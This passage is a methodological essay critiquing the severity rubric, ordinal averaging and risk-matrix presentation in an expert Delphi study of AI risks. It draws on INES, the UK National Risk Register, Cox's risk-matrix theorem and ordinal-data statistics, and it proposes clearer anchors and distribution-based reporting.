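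Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario's description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because they worried that a more specific version, such as one giving a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. The experts' comments show that they filled in the details differently. One expert rating dangerous capabilities assumed controls on computing power and mandatory tests before release. Another, rating the loss of human agency, assumed only basic labels on the origin of content, takedowns and choice screens. If the first hazard's score falls further than the second's, the reason may be the policies the raters imagined.

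Finally, raters must know whether to assume that the harm occurs. The Delphi study did not ask its experts to assume this. Its lowest level runs from no harm to minor injuries, so experts could use it for the chance that nothing happens. Suppose an expert gives a hazard a 60% chance of causing no harm and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her mean severity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.6, which is between "minor" and "substantial", although she expects any harm that occurs to be catastrophic. If the scale had a separate answer for "no harm", readers could calculate mean severity with or without the chance that nothing happens.

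### The Delphi study's rubric

Three of the rubric's ten columns show how its levels work:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
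| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. The levels come from Mylius's scale for rating individual incidents.

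Saeri and colleagues adapted that scale to rate whole hazards over five years, which made the lower levels hard to use. A loss of less than $10,000 is a sensible definition of "negligible" for a single incident, but it is almost impossible as a five-year total for the whole world. One expert gave "negligible" no points because job losses among new software engineers had already passed $10,000 in 2025. Another noted that a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases could cost someone that much in a single lawsuit. A single death anywhere makes the harm "substantial", so an expert who adds up the world's losses has, in practice, only the top three levels to choose from.

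Not every expert considered total losses worldwide. One expert on environmental harm wrote about companies with good environmental governance and concluded that harm there would stay "minor or moderate". That judgment may be fair for those companies, but it can't sensibly be averaged with a judgment about all the world's data centres.

The words in some cells don't match the numbers. The financial anchor for "catastrophic" pairs "economic collapse" with $100 billion, which is about a tenth of one percent of what the world economy produces in a year. The scale puts election interference at "minor", the same level as a $10,000 loss.

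### The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion

A loss of $50 billion has no level on the scale because it is above the maximum for "severe" and below the minimum for "catastrophic". The same gap appears in the column for property damage.

In the original version, "catastrophic" began where "severe" ended. After the pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the floor for "catastrophic", partly because research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or higher, but they left the ceiling for "severe" where it was, which created a gap. They considered adding a level to fill it but decided that this would make the survey more demanding without making the ratings much more precise. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have been simpler. The level would then have covered a thousandfold range of losses, which is still narrower than the ten-thousandfold range of deaths it covers, from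 100 to a million.

The scale has no category for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and at least one expert asked which to choose. Two experts who both expect a loss of $50 billion could give ratings a full level apart. If experts put 5 of their 100 points on losses in this gap, moving those points from "severe" to "catastrophic" would raise a risk's mean score by 0.05, which is the difference between the first and fifth risks in the ranking.

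Real estimates are likely to fall in the gap. The threshold was moved because damage already exceeds $10 billion a year, which comes to more than $50 billion over five years.

### What a death is worth on the scale

Since one level covers both deaths and money, each boundary implies an exchange rate between them. "Catastrophic" begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, and $100 billion divided by 1 million is $100,000 a death. The other boundaries give different rates:

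| Boundary | Deaths | Financial loss | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Start of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| End of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Start of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

A death therefore counts for a tenth as much at the threshold of catastrophe as it does lower on the scale. Before the pilot it counted for a hundredth as much, so raising the financial threshold made the scale more consistent, though it also created the gap.

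Governments put a price on safety using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation used for 2024. That is about 14 times the dollars per death at the scale's lower boundaries and 137 times the dollars per death at the threshold of catastrophe. At the department's value, a million deaths would equal $13.7 trillion, and $100 billion would equal about 7,300 deaths.

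This comparison is imperfect because the official value is meant for small risks spread over many people, not for a disaster that kills a million. It also rises with income, so a worldwide average would be well below the American figure. But even at $1 million a death, the financial threshold for catastrophe would have to be ten times higher to match the threshold for deaths.

Other definitions differ just as widely. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its title gives a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses caused by AI, which implies $200 million per death, 2,000 times the Delphi study's rate.

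Readers of Mylius's tracker can avoid the problem by looking at one column at a time. That isn't possible with the Delphi study, because its experts had to rate every kind of harm on the same five-level scale.

### "Or" and the event each expert had in mind

MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, publishes the rubric with an instruction to the experts. If a hazard could cause several types of harm, they were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. An attack that kills 900,000 people and costs $5 billion is therefore "severe", while a $100 billion loss that kills nobody is "catastrophic".

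One expert showed that job losses alone can reach the scale's top level, catastrophe. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each are out of work for a year, they lose $100 billion, which is enough for that rating. The expert noted that this could happen in a future that is good for society overall.

The experts' comments suggest that they used different columns even for the same hazard. When rating large-scale disinformation and surveillance, one expert chose the column for democratic norms and thought about elections. Another thought about deaths in the war in Ukraine, and gave almost no points to "negligible" or "minor" because people had already died. On power centralization, one expert estimated what investors would lose if dominant AI companies squeezed out new labs, while another discussed the ten largest companies' share of the American stock market.

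The experts also read the period differently. Comments on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud all divide the $100 billion financial threshold by five and treat it as $20 billion a year. The comments are anonymous, so they may all come from one person. On that reading, whoever wrote them considers AI-assisted cyberattacks and financial scams already catastrophic, and the probability of catastrophe should be close to 100%. The panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, so at most about a fifth of those who rated that risk can have been certain of catastrophe. The rest must have read the threshold or the evidence differently.

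The published probability combines all these events, and readers tend to remember the most frightening one. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". The article gives the full definition further down, including the $100 billion, but anyone who reads only the opening will probably take 21% as the probability of mass death. The experts' answers don't support that reading, because some of the 21% is for financial losses or political collapse, and the experts weren't asked how much.

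### The case for one imperfect rubric

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. They argue that a study of 24 very different risks needed one rubric, and say they adapted the best one they could find. They tested it with six experts, who thought aloud while completing the survey. They also recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors.

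The defence is fairly persuasive if the aim is a rough ranking. If the experts had rated environmental harm only in tonnes of carbon and fraud only in dollars, nobody could have compared the two. A longer rubric would also have tired the experts, who already had to rate vulnerability and responsibility for many groups. Having people think aloud as they take a survey is a good way to find confusing questions, although six people are unlikely to find all of them.

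This argument is less persuasive for the headline finding that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line. They nonetheless write that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The two frameworks they cite are American dam safety guidelines, which focus on loss of life, so they are a poor precedent for judging a 10% chance that AI costs the world $100 billion.

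A separate study of the anchors would help, especially if it asked experts directly how much of one harm they would accept to avoid another. But even if the experts agreed on these trade-offs, it would still be unclear whether the numbers refer to one event or to a total, and what the world is assumed to be like without AI. Those are decisions more for whoever writes the scale than for a panel.

### Scales with steps of a known size

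Since 1990, nuclear regulators have used a scale with more clearly defined steps. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency designed it so that each level is about ten times as severe as the one below.

The scale rates releases into the atmosphere by a physical quantity, their radioactivity expressed as an equivalent release of iodine-131. Level 5 means hundreds to thousands of terabecquerels, level 6 means thousands to tens of thousands, and level 7 means more than that. Other substances are converted using published factors. For example, a terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 of iodine-131 because it exposes people to more radiation over time. Each conversion factor is also an exchange rate, but specialists can check it against measured doses.

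INES shares some of the Delphi rubric's weaknesses. It separately rates an event's effects on people and the environment, on the barriers inside a plant and on the plant's safety systems, then uses the highest of the three levels. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is at level 5 because it badly damaged a reactor core, although little radiation escaped. The 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, killed four people and is also at level 5. The top level, 7, has no upper limit, so it includes both Chernobyl and Fukushima, even though Chernobyl released several times as much radioactivity.

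The UK's National Risk Register compares hazards as different as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, so its task is closer to the Delphi study's. It rates impact on five levels, each representing harm several times larger than the one below. In the 2023 edition, the top level starts above 1,000 deaths or at an economic cost in the tens of billions of pounds. Treating those thresholds as equivalent implies a value of at least £10 million per death, which is much closer to official values than $100,000 is.

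The register's "reasonable worst-case scenario" is even more useful. For each risk, officials describe one specific event that is bad but plausible, then assess its likelihood and impact, so everyone rates the same event. However, the register contains little about milder or even worse versions, and the method is difficult to apply to harm that builds up gradually. The 2023 edition listed AI as a long-term "chronic" risk and did not place it on the matrix with the others.

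### A rewritten anchor

The Delphi rubric describes severe physical harm as "mass casualties to large-scale loss of life (up to 1 million)". For AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, a clearer question and anchor might read:

> Consider the deadliest cyberattack on hospitals, anywhere in the world, that begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031. Count only attacks that would have failed without an AI system. Assume that governments and companies keep the safeguards they have on 1 January 2027 and add no others.
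>
> **Level 4:** within a year, the attack causes 100 to 999 more deaths than would have occurred without it.

The other levels follow in steps of ten, with no gaps:

| Level | Additional deaths within a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | No such attack occurs |
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1 to 9 |
| 3 | 10 to 99 |
| 4 | 100 to 999 |
| 5 | 1,000 or more |

Experts would spread 100 points over the six levels, as in the Delphi study. Since level 0 is separate, a reader can see how likely the experts think an attack is and how deadly they expect it to be if it happens. The experts would also answer a second question about the costliest attack, with levels in dollars. This question needs to be separate partly because the costliest attack may not be the deadliest. Criminals who shut down a billing system could cost hospitals billions without delaying any operations.

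This version still has problems. Nobody can observe the deaths that would have happened anyway, so researchers would have to estimate the additional ones from hospital records. It may also be hard to establish that an attack would have failed without AI. The question also leaves out the deaths from hundreds of smaller attacks, which together could easily outnumber those from the worst one, so a health ministry would probably want to ask about the total as well.

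The question also makes hospital attacks harder to compare with hazards that mainly cost money, such as fraud. Anyone ranking them together still has to choose a value for a death, but they can print it beside the ranking so that readers who disagree can substitute their own.

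## What an average such as 6.8 or 8.6 can mean

Even if every rater answers the same well-defined question, someone still has to choose a number for each level and a way to summarise the answers. These choices affect the gap between two hazards' scores and can change which hazard is rated worse.

### From five points to ten

A score of 6.8 out of 10 may have begun as an average of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Doubling is the obvious conversion, but the lowest rating on the original scale is 1, so a hazard that every expert considers negligible would get 2 out of 10. The alternative is to stretch the scale so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 10:

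score out of 10 = (rating − 1) × 2.5

| Average on the 1-to-5 scale | Doubled | Stretched to 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest possible) | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 (middle) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 4.3 | 8.6 | 8.25 |
| 5 (highest possible) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Doubling and stretching both keep the hazards in the same order, and either is fine if the publisher explains which was used. Without that explanation, a reader may think that 6.8 is well above the middle of the scale, when the middle of a doubled scale is 6.0. The highest mean severity in the Delphi study, 3.49, becomes 7.0 if doubled and 6.2 if stretched. A journalist who doubled one year's score and stretched the next year's would report a fall of about 0.75 points even if no expert had changed their ratings. On the doubled scale, that is about as large as the smallest reduction the panel expected from pragmatic mitigations.

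### When the ranking depends on the codes

The numbers 1 to 5 are codes for levels that the scale describes in words. Other increasing numbers would keep the levels in the same order but can change which hazard has the higher average. Suppose every expert rates hazard A "substantial" (level 3), while 60% rate hazard B "minor" (level 2) and 40% rate it "severe" (level 4).

| Codes for the five levels | Mean for A | Mean for B |
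|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

A has the higher mean with the usual codes, and B has the higher mean with the other two sets. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists the doubling codes in the last row among the ways to number a five-level scale, so they aren't a contrived choice. B has the higher mean whenever the step from substantial to severe is more than one and a half times the step from minor to substantial. On the Delphi study's scale, "minor" means no deaths, "substantial" means at most 99 and "severe" means up to a million, so anyone counting deaths would normally put B first.

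The median depends only on the order of the levels, not on the codes chosen for them. It is "substantial" for A and "minor" for B under all three sets of codes. However, B's median would still be "minor" if the 40% had answered "catastrophic" instead of "severe", so the median is a poor summary for anyone worried about disasters.

To check whether a ranking depends on the codes, one can compare the share of each hazard's ratings at or above each level. If one hazard's share is at least as large as the other's at every level, and larger at one or more, it has the higher mean under any codes that increase from level to level. Economists call this *stochastic dominance*. If each hazard has the larger share at some level, either can rank first, depending on the codes. All of A's ratings reach "substantial", against 40% of B's, but none of A's reach "severe", against 40% of B's, so their order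 depends on the codes.

In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with invented answers from 100 Marines and 100 students about how often they feel sad. The students average 3.62 on a five-point scale and the Marines 2.75, but 30 Marines are always sad, compared with 20 students. If "always" counted as 14 instead of 5, the Marines' average would be slightly higher. They conclude that comparing means or medians is meaningful only if the whole distributions are in the same order as the means or medians. That standard is fair for codes that haven't been linked to any quantity, but it seems too strict for codes that have. If each level were a known number of deaths, the hazard with more expected deaths would be worse in that respect, whatever the distributions looked like.

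The top of the Delphi ranking fails this test. Competitive dynamics has a higher mean than power centralization (3.49 against 3.47), but power centralization has a higher probability of catastrophe (18.0% against 16.6%). Suppose the step from severe to catastrophic counted for ten ordinary steps, so that catastrophic became 14 instead of 5. This would add nine times the probability of catastrophe to each mean:

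| Risk | Published mean | Mean if catastrophic counts as 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 5.43 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 5.38 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 5.09 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 4.98 |
| False information | 3.44 | 4.59 |

The order changes, and the gap between the highest and lowest of the five grows from 0.05 to more than 0.8. AI misalignment might also overtake false information. Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic mitigations cut the probability of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual. With the new codes, misalignment would rank above false information if misalignment's published mean exceeds roughly 3.1.

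The code of 14 is arbitrary, and the intervals around these probabilities are wide enough that the new order is uncertain too. But ten steps is a modest allowance for catastrophe, which on this scale starts at a thousand times the financial loss of "severe".

### Equal means, unequal disasters

Two hazards can also have the same mean but very different chances of disaster. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains its results chart with an example in which the five levels have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, for a mean of 2.55. A hazard with probabilities of 10%, 35%, 45%, 10% and 0% has the same mean. The table lists these as hazards C and D, with illustrative death tolls for each level.

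| Level | Deaths | Hazard C | Hazard D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 Minor | 0 | 30% | 35% |
| 3 Substantial | 10 | 30% | 45% |
| 4 Severe | 10,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 Catastrophic | 1,000,000 | 5% | 0% |
| **Mean severity** | | **2.55** | **2.55** |
| **Expected deaths** | | **about 51,500** | **about 1,000** |

Of C's 51,500 expected deaths, 50,000 come from the 5% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed 10 million people, the total would be about 501,500. The raters never gave a number of deaths for any level, and the top level has no upper limit, so the size of the difference between C and D depends largely on the death tolls chosen for the second column. But C has more expected deaths than D with any death tolls that the Delphi study's rubric allows at each level.

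A milder version of this appears in the Delphi results. Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same mean, but their probabilities of catastrophe are 21.5% and 12.8%. If every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, which the rubric doesn't require, that difference would be 87,000 expected deaths.

The distinction matters for budgets. Saeri and colleagues say that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. A manager who followed that advice but used mean severity to measure expected harm would give C and D the same budget.

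Better anchors only partly solve this. If each level means ten times as much harm as the one below, equal steps on the scale have a consistent meaning, but the mean represents a typical order of magnitude. Suppose one expert expects 10 deaths and another expects 1,000, two levels apart. The average of their ratings is the level in between, which stands for 100 deaths, while the average of their estimates is 505. The figure of 100 reasonably describes the panel's middle view, but it is about five times too low for planning hospital capacity or setting an insurance premium.

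### Multiplying severity by likelihood

Many organisations rate severity and likelihood separately, then look up the combination in a *risk matrix*, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared these colours with likelihood multiplied by severity, both as actual quantities. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs share a colour even though one hazard is far worse than the other. In other pairs, the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

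Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both leaks are frequent enough for the top likelihood category, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second. An engineer could avoid the mistake by rating the weekly total instead of the single spill, but the matrix has no rule for which to rate.

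Cox also worked out how a matrix would have to be coloured to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his three conditions:

- *Weak consistency* means that every hazard in a red cell is a bigger risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- *Betweenness* means that a small increase in severity and likelihood can't take a hazard straight from green to red.
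- *Consistent colouring* means that equal risks get the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

These conditions rule out most colourings. Consider a three-by-three matrix in which likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds. If the centre cell is green and the cell to its right, with higher severity, is red, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.65 is green, and its risk is 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.70 is red, although its risk is only 0.25. The same problem arises wherever a red cell shares an edge with a green one, so a consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

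Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions: the lowest row and the lowest column are green, the top corner is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A hazard in the lowest likelihood category must therefore be green even at the highest severity. Colouring that cell red for fear of rare catastrophes breaks Cox's rules, but risk managers may have a good reason to do it. The result assumes that the categories divide each quantity into equal parts. If the top severity level covers harms thousands of times larger than the level below, a rare catastrophe can easily be the biggest risk on the grid.

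According to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, most of the oil-industry papers in one review had inconsistently coloured risk matrices. Some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

Cox argues that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when more severe hazards are less likely. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides severity and likelihood at 0.5, and each hazard's likelihood equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14. The matrix rates this risk as low because both values are below 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a likelihood of 0.05 and a risk of only 0.035, but the matrix rates it as medium because its severity is above 0.5. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one. Someone who used the matrix to decide whether a medium or a low risk was larger would always be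 wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether this happens with real hazards. They used 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, with Canadian data on how common each one was. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, but all of them were smaller than the risks rated medium. Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only when they generated additional hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

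This is only slightly reassuring. The infections' frequencies came from data, but for the severities the researchers converted their own ratings on the matrix's scale into numbers from 10 to 100,000. The "true" risks therefore shared half their inputs with the matrix they were supposed to test.

### Risk priority numbers

Engineers often multiply rating codes. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways a product can fail and rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. They multiply the three ratings to get the *risk priority number*, and address the failure with the highest number first.

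The numbers run from 1 to 1,000, but Quality Digest points out that only 120 values are possible, and they are unevenly spaced. The highest are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720. Raising severity from 9 to 10 adds 100 to the number if the other two ratings are both 10, but only 1 if they are both 1. The AI developer's framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If each rating runs from 1 to 4, only 16 of the whole numbers from 1 to 64 can occur as scores.

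Very different failures can also get the same score. A life-threatening fault rated 10 for severity, 6 for likelihood and 2 for detection scores 120, and so does a barely noticeable fault rated 2, 6 and 10. Krisper objects to the detection rating in particular, asking whether a hazard is any less severe because someone can detect it. Detection doesn't make a hazard less severe, but it can prevent harm, as when a factory finds a cracked brake before the car leaves the building. The better objection is that nobody has shown how much protection each point represents. Improving the detection rating from 10 to 5 halves the priority number whether inspectors catch half of the faulty brakes or nearly all of them.

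Adding codes can work better than multiplying them if the levels rise by a constant factor. Suppose each severity level means ten times the harm of the one below, and each likelihood level ten times the probability. Going up one level in either rating then multiplies expected harm by ten, so the sum of the two codes ranks hazards by expected harm, at least to the nearest order of magnitude. Krisper notes that the car industry's hazard analysis adds ratings on roughly logarithmic scales, but he complains that the boundaries between levels are vague. Its exposure ratings, for example, distinguish "a few times a year" from "once a month or more", and a one-level difference in the final result can double or halve the development work.

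### Two axes from one set of answers

The Delphi study's results page has a chart that looks like a risk matrix, with mean severity on the horizontal axis and the probability of substantial harm or worse on the vertical axis. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* describes points further up and to the right as "both more severe and more likely".

In an ordinary risk matrix, severity and likelihood come from separate judgments. Here, both axes summarise the same probabilities, which is easiest to see by writing mean severity in a different way:

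mean severity = 1 + P(minor or worse) + P(substantial or worse) + P(severe or worse) + P(catastrophic)

The value on the vertical axis is one of the terms used to calculate the value on the horizontal axis. If an expert moves 10 percentage points from "minor" to "substantial", the hazard moves up the chart by 10 percentage points and right by 0.1. Part of the chart's upward slope therefore comes from the arithmetic and would appear whatever the experts believed.

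The arithmetic also leaves parts of the chart empty. If the probability of substantial harm or worse is 50%, mean severity must be between 2.0 and 3.5. More importantly, the chart doesn't distinguish unlikely but disastrous hazards from minor ones. A hazard with a 95% chance of negligible harm and a 5% chance of catastrophe has a mean severity of 1.2 and appears in the bottom left corner, with the hazards that seem to matter least. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, this hazard's expected toll is 50,000 deaths, nearly as high as hazard C's.

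Readers would also misjudge C and D. The two have the same mean severity, but D would appear directly above C because its probability of substantial harm or worse is 55%, compared with 50% for C. Anyone following MIT's instructions would conclude that D is equally severe and more likely, although C has about 50 times as many expected deaths.

A better horizontal axis would show the average severity of the harm when it is at least substantial. For C, this is (0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5) ÷ 0.50, or 3.50. For D, it is 3.18. D would then appear above C and to its left, as a more likely but less severe hazard. The rare catastrophe would be at the far right, with a score of 5. These scores would still depend on the codes, but the two axes would measure different things. MIT already has the data to draw this chart.

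### The dispute over averaging

Researchers routinely average ordinal ratings, and it isn't obvious that this often leads them to wrong conclusions. Schnuerch and colleagues cite Geoff Norman, a medical education researcher, as a defender of the practice. The defence relies on studies going back to the 1930s, which found that common tests for comparing means usually give the right answer even if the data are skewed or come from a scale with only a few levels. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, supports this view, finding that such tests had clear advantages over tests based only on ranks. Real differences were slightly harder to detect with a rating scale than with a continuous measure, but a sample about 25% larger would compensate.

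Jamieson, an earlier critic, argues that averages can be unsuitable even if the steps between levels are equal, because ratings are often skewed or polarised. If half of a class loves a laboratory course and the other half hates it, the average is a neutral rating that no student gave. The same problem arises when a panel is split between "minor" and "severe".

Liddell and Kruschke make the most serious challenge in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018). They looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which are agree-or-disagree questions. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers assigned to answers as ordinary measurements. They then showed that this can cause three kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a difference between averages when the groups' underlying opinions are the same on average. A *miss* is a real difference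 that the averages don't show. In an *inversion*, the group with the higher underlying opinion gets the lower average.

These errors come from fitting opinions into a limited number of levels. Suppose each expert's view of a hazard's severity can be any number, and the expert rounds it to the nearest level from 1 to 5. Anyone whose view is above 5 has to answer 5. The following table compares a panel whose members mostly agree with three panels whose members don't, assuming that views within each panel follow a bell curve.

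| Panel | Average view | Standard deviation of views | Average rating | Error in comparison with the united panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 | |
| Divided, same average view | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 | False alarm |
| Divided, higher average view | 5.0 | 2 | 4.23 | Inversion |
| Divided, much higher average view | 5.6 | 2 | 4.48 | Miss |

Capping ratings at 5 lowers the divided panels' averages more, because many of their members have views far above 5. Severity ratings for AI are especially prone to this problem. "Catastrophic" has no upper limit on the Delphi study's scale, and the experts disagreed more about the severity of misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical record, than about that of risks such as cybercrime.

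Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging ratings from several ordinal questions neither removed the errors nor reduced them. Some defenders of averaging accept that a single rating is ordinal but argue that the average of many ratings behaves like a real measurement. Even if they were right, this wouldn't help the Delphi study much, because its experts gave only one set of probabilities for each risk and scenario.

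Rank-based tests don't remove the dependence on numeric codes either. Saeri and colleagues used one to check whether pragmatic mitigations lowered severity, and found a statistically significant reduction for all 24 risks. But the test starts from each expert's mean severity, which already depends on the codes 1 to 5.

*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) takes a middle position. It argues that statistical tests rarely assume any particular type of scale, so researchers should check the assumptions their tests do make instead of following Stevens's list of permitted statistics. That seems right, and it suggests that when the same experts rate the same risk under two scenarios, the averages are probably good enough to show which scenario they consider worse. Averages are a much weaker basis for ranking 24 risks rated by different groups of experts, because the groups may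 differ in how divided they are.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend *ordered-probit* models, which estimate the average view, the spread of views and the boundaries between levels from the share of ratings at each level. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with free software. These models describe ratings better than a simple average, but they usually assume that views follow a bell curve, and they would need adapting for a survey in which each expert gives five probabilities instead of one rating. Their results also measure opinion, so they can't show how many people a hazard would kill.

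### What to report with the mean

Publishers can avoid most of these problems by printing the distribution next to the mean. The clearest way is to give the probability of reaching each level:

| Probability of harm at this level or worse | Hazard C | Hazard D |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80% | 90% |
| Substantial | 50% | 55% |
| Severe | 20% | 10% |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 0% |

A regulator who wants to prevent frequent, moderate harm can see that D is worse, and one who wants to prevent disasters can see that C is worse. If there is room for only one figure, the probability of reaching a named level is more informative than the mean, provided the publisher chooses the level before seeing the results. Otherwise the publisher could easily pick "substantial" to make D look worse or "severe" to make C look worse.

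People who need a colour or a warning level can get one from the same information. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), written for public warning services, proposes a method that derives the warning level from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity. It also includes a way to evaluate the warnings afterwards, which conventional matrices lack.

Every figure also needs an interval, and a ranking needs intervals for the differences between hazards. The 95% intervals for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly, but this doesn't settle whether the gap between the two estimates could be due to which experts took part. A researcher can check by bootstrapping the gap itself, which would also show how often each risk comes first across the resamples. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can do this.

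With invented figures for the interval and the panel, an entry for hazard C might read:

> Based on ratings from 60 experts, the estimated probability of at least minor harm by September 2030 under business as usual is 80%, of at least substantial harm 50%, of at least severe harm 20%, and of catastrophic harm 5% (95% interval 3% to 8%).

Readers can calculate the mean, 2.55, by adding 1 to the sum of the four probabilities, but they could not work out the probabilities from the mean alone.

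## Whether raters agree and use the scale alike

The 95% interval in hazard C's entry, 3% to 8%, doesn't show whether the experts agree. If half of a 400-person panel rates a hazard 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, the mean is 5 and its 95% interval runs from about 4.7 to 5.3, although nobody gave a rating near 5. The interval is narrow only because the panel is large. A 95% interval also doesn't show whether two experts who both answered 8 meant the same thing.

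### Why two experts give different numbers

Experts can give different ratings because they hold different beliefs about the world, read the question differently, or use numbers differently.

The Delphi study's experts clearly held different beliefs about AI systems that pursue their own goals. One predicted that by 2030 leading models could complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and so could sustain cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Another doubted that any publicly available AI tools are advanced enough to form their own goals. New evidence could settle much of this disagreement.

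The experts on discrimination may have read the scale differently. One put 70 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic", while warning that AI could shut entire groups out of jobs, housing or healthcare. Another thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year, a rate that would reach the catastrophic level over five years. Both could be expecting much the same events, but if one was thinking of unequal treatment and the other of money, their answers would fall at different levels of the rubric.

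Differences in how experts use the numbers are harder to spot, because experts rarely explain how they choose their scores. Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that an AI-assisted pandemic would kill a million people. Each scores a single death as 0 and adds a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in deaths. Ana reserves 10 for ten billion deaths, slightly more than the world's population, so she gives the pandemic a 6. Ben uses 10 for the worst pandemic he considers possible, about 30 million deaths, so he gives it an 8. Their average is 7, which means ten million deaths on Ana's scale and fewer than 200,000 on Ben's.

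### What agreement statistics measure

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the hazards:

ICC = variance between hazards ÷ (variance between hazards + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The remaining variance covers everything else, such as a rater who is unusually worried about one hazard or who clicks the wrong box.

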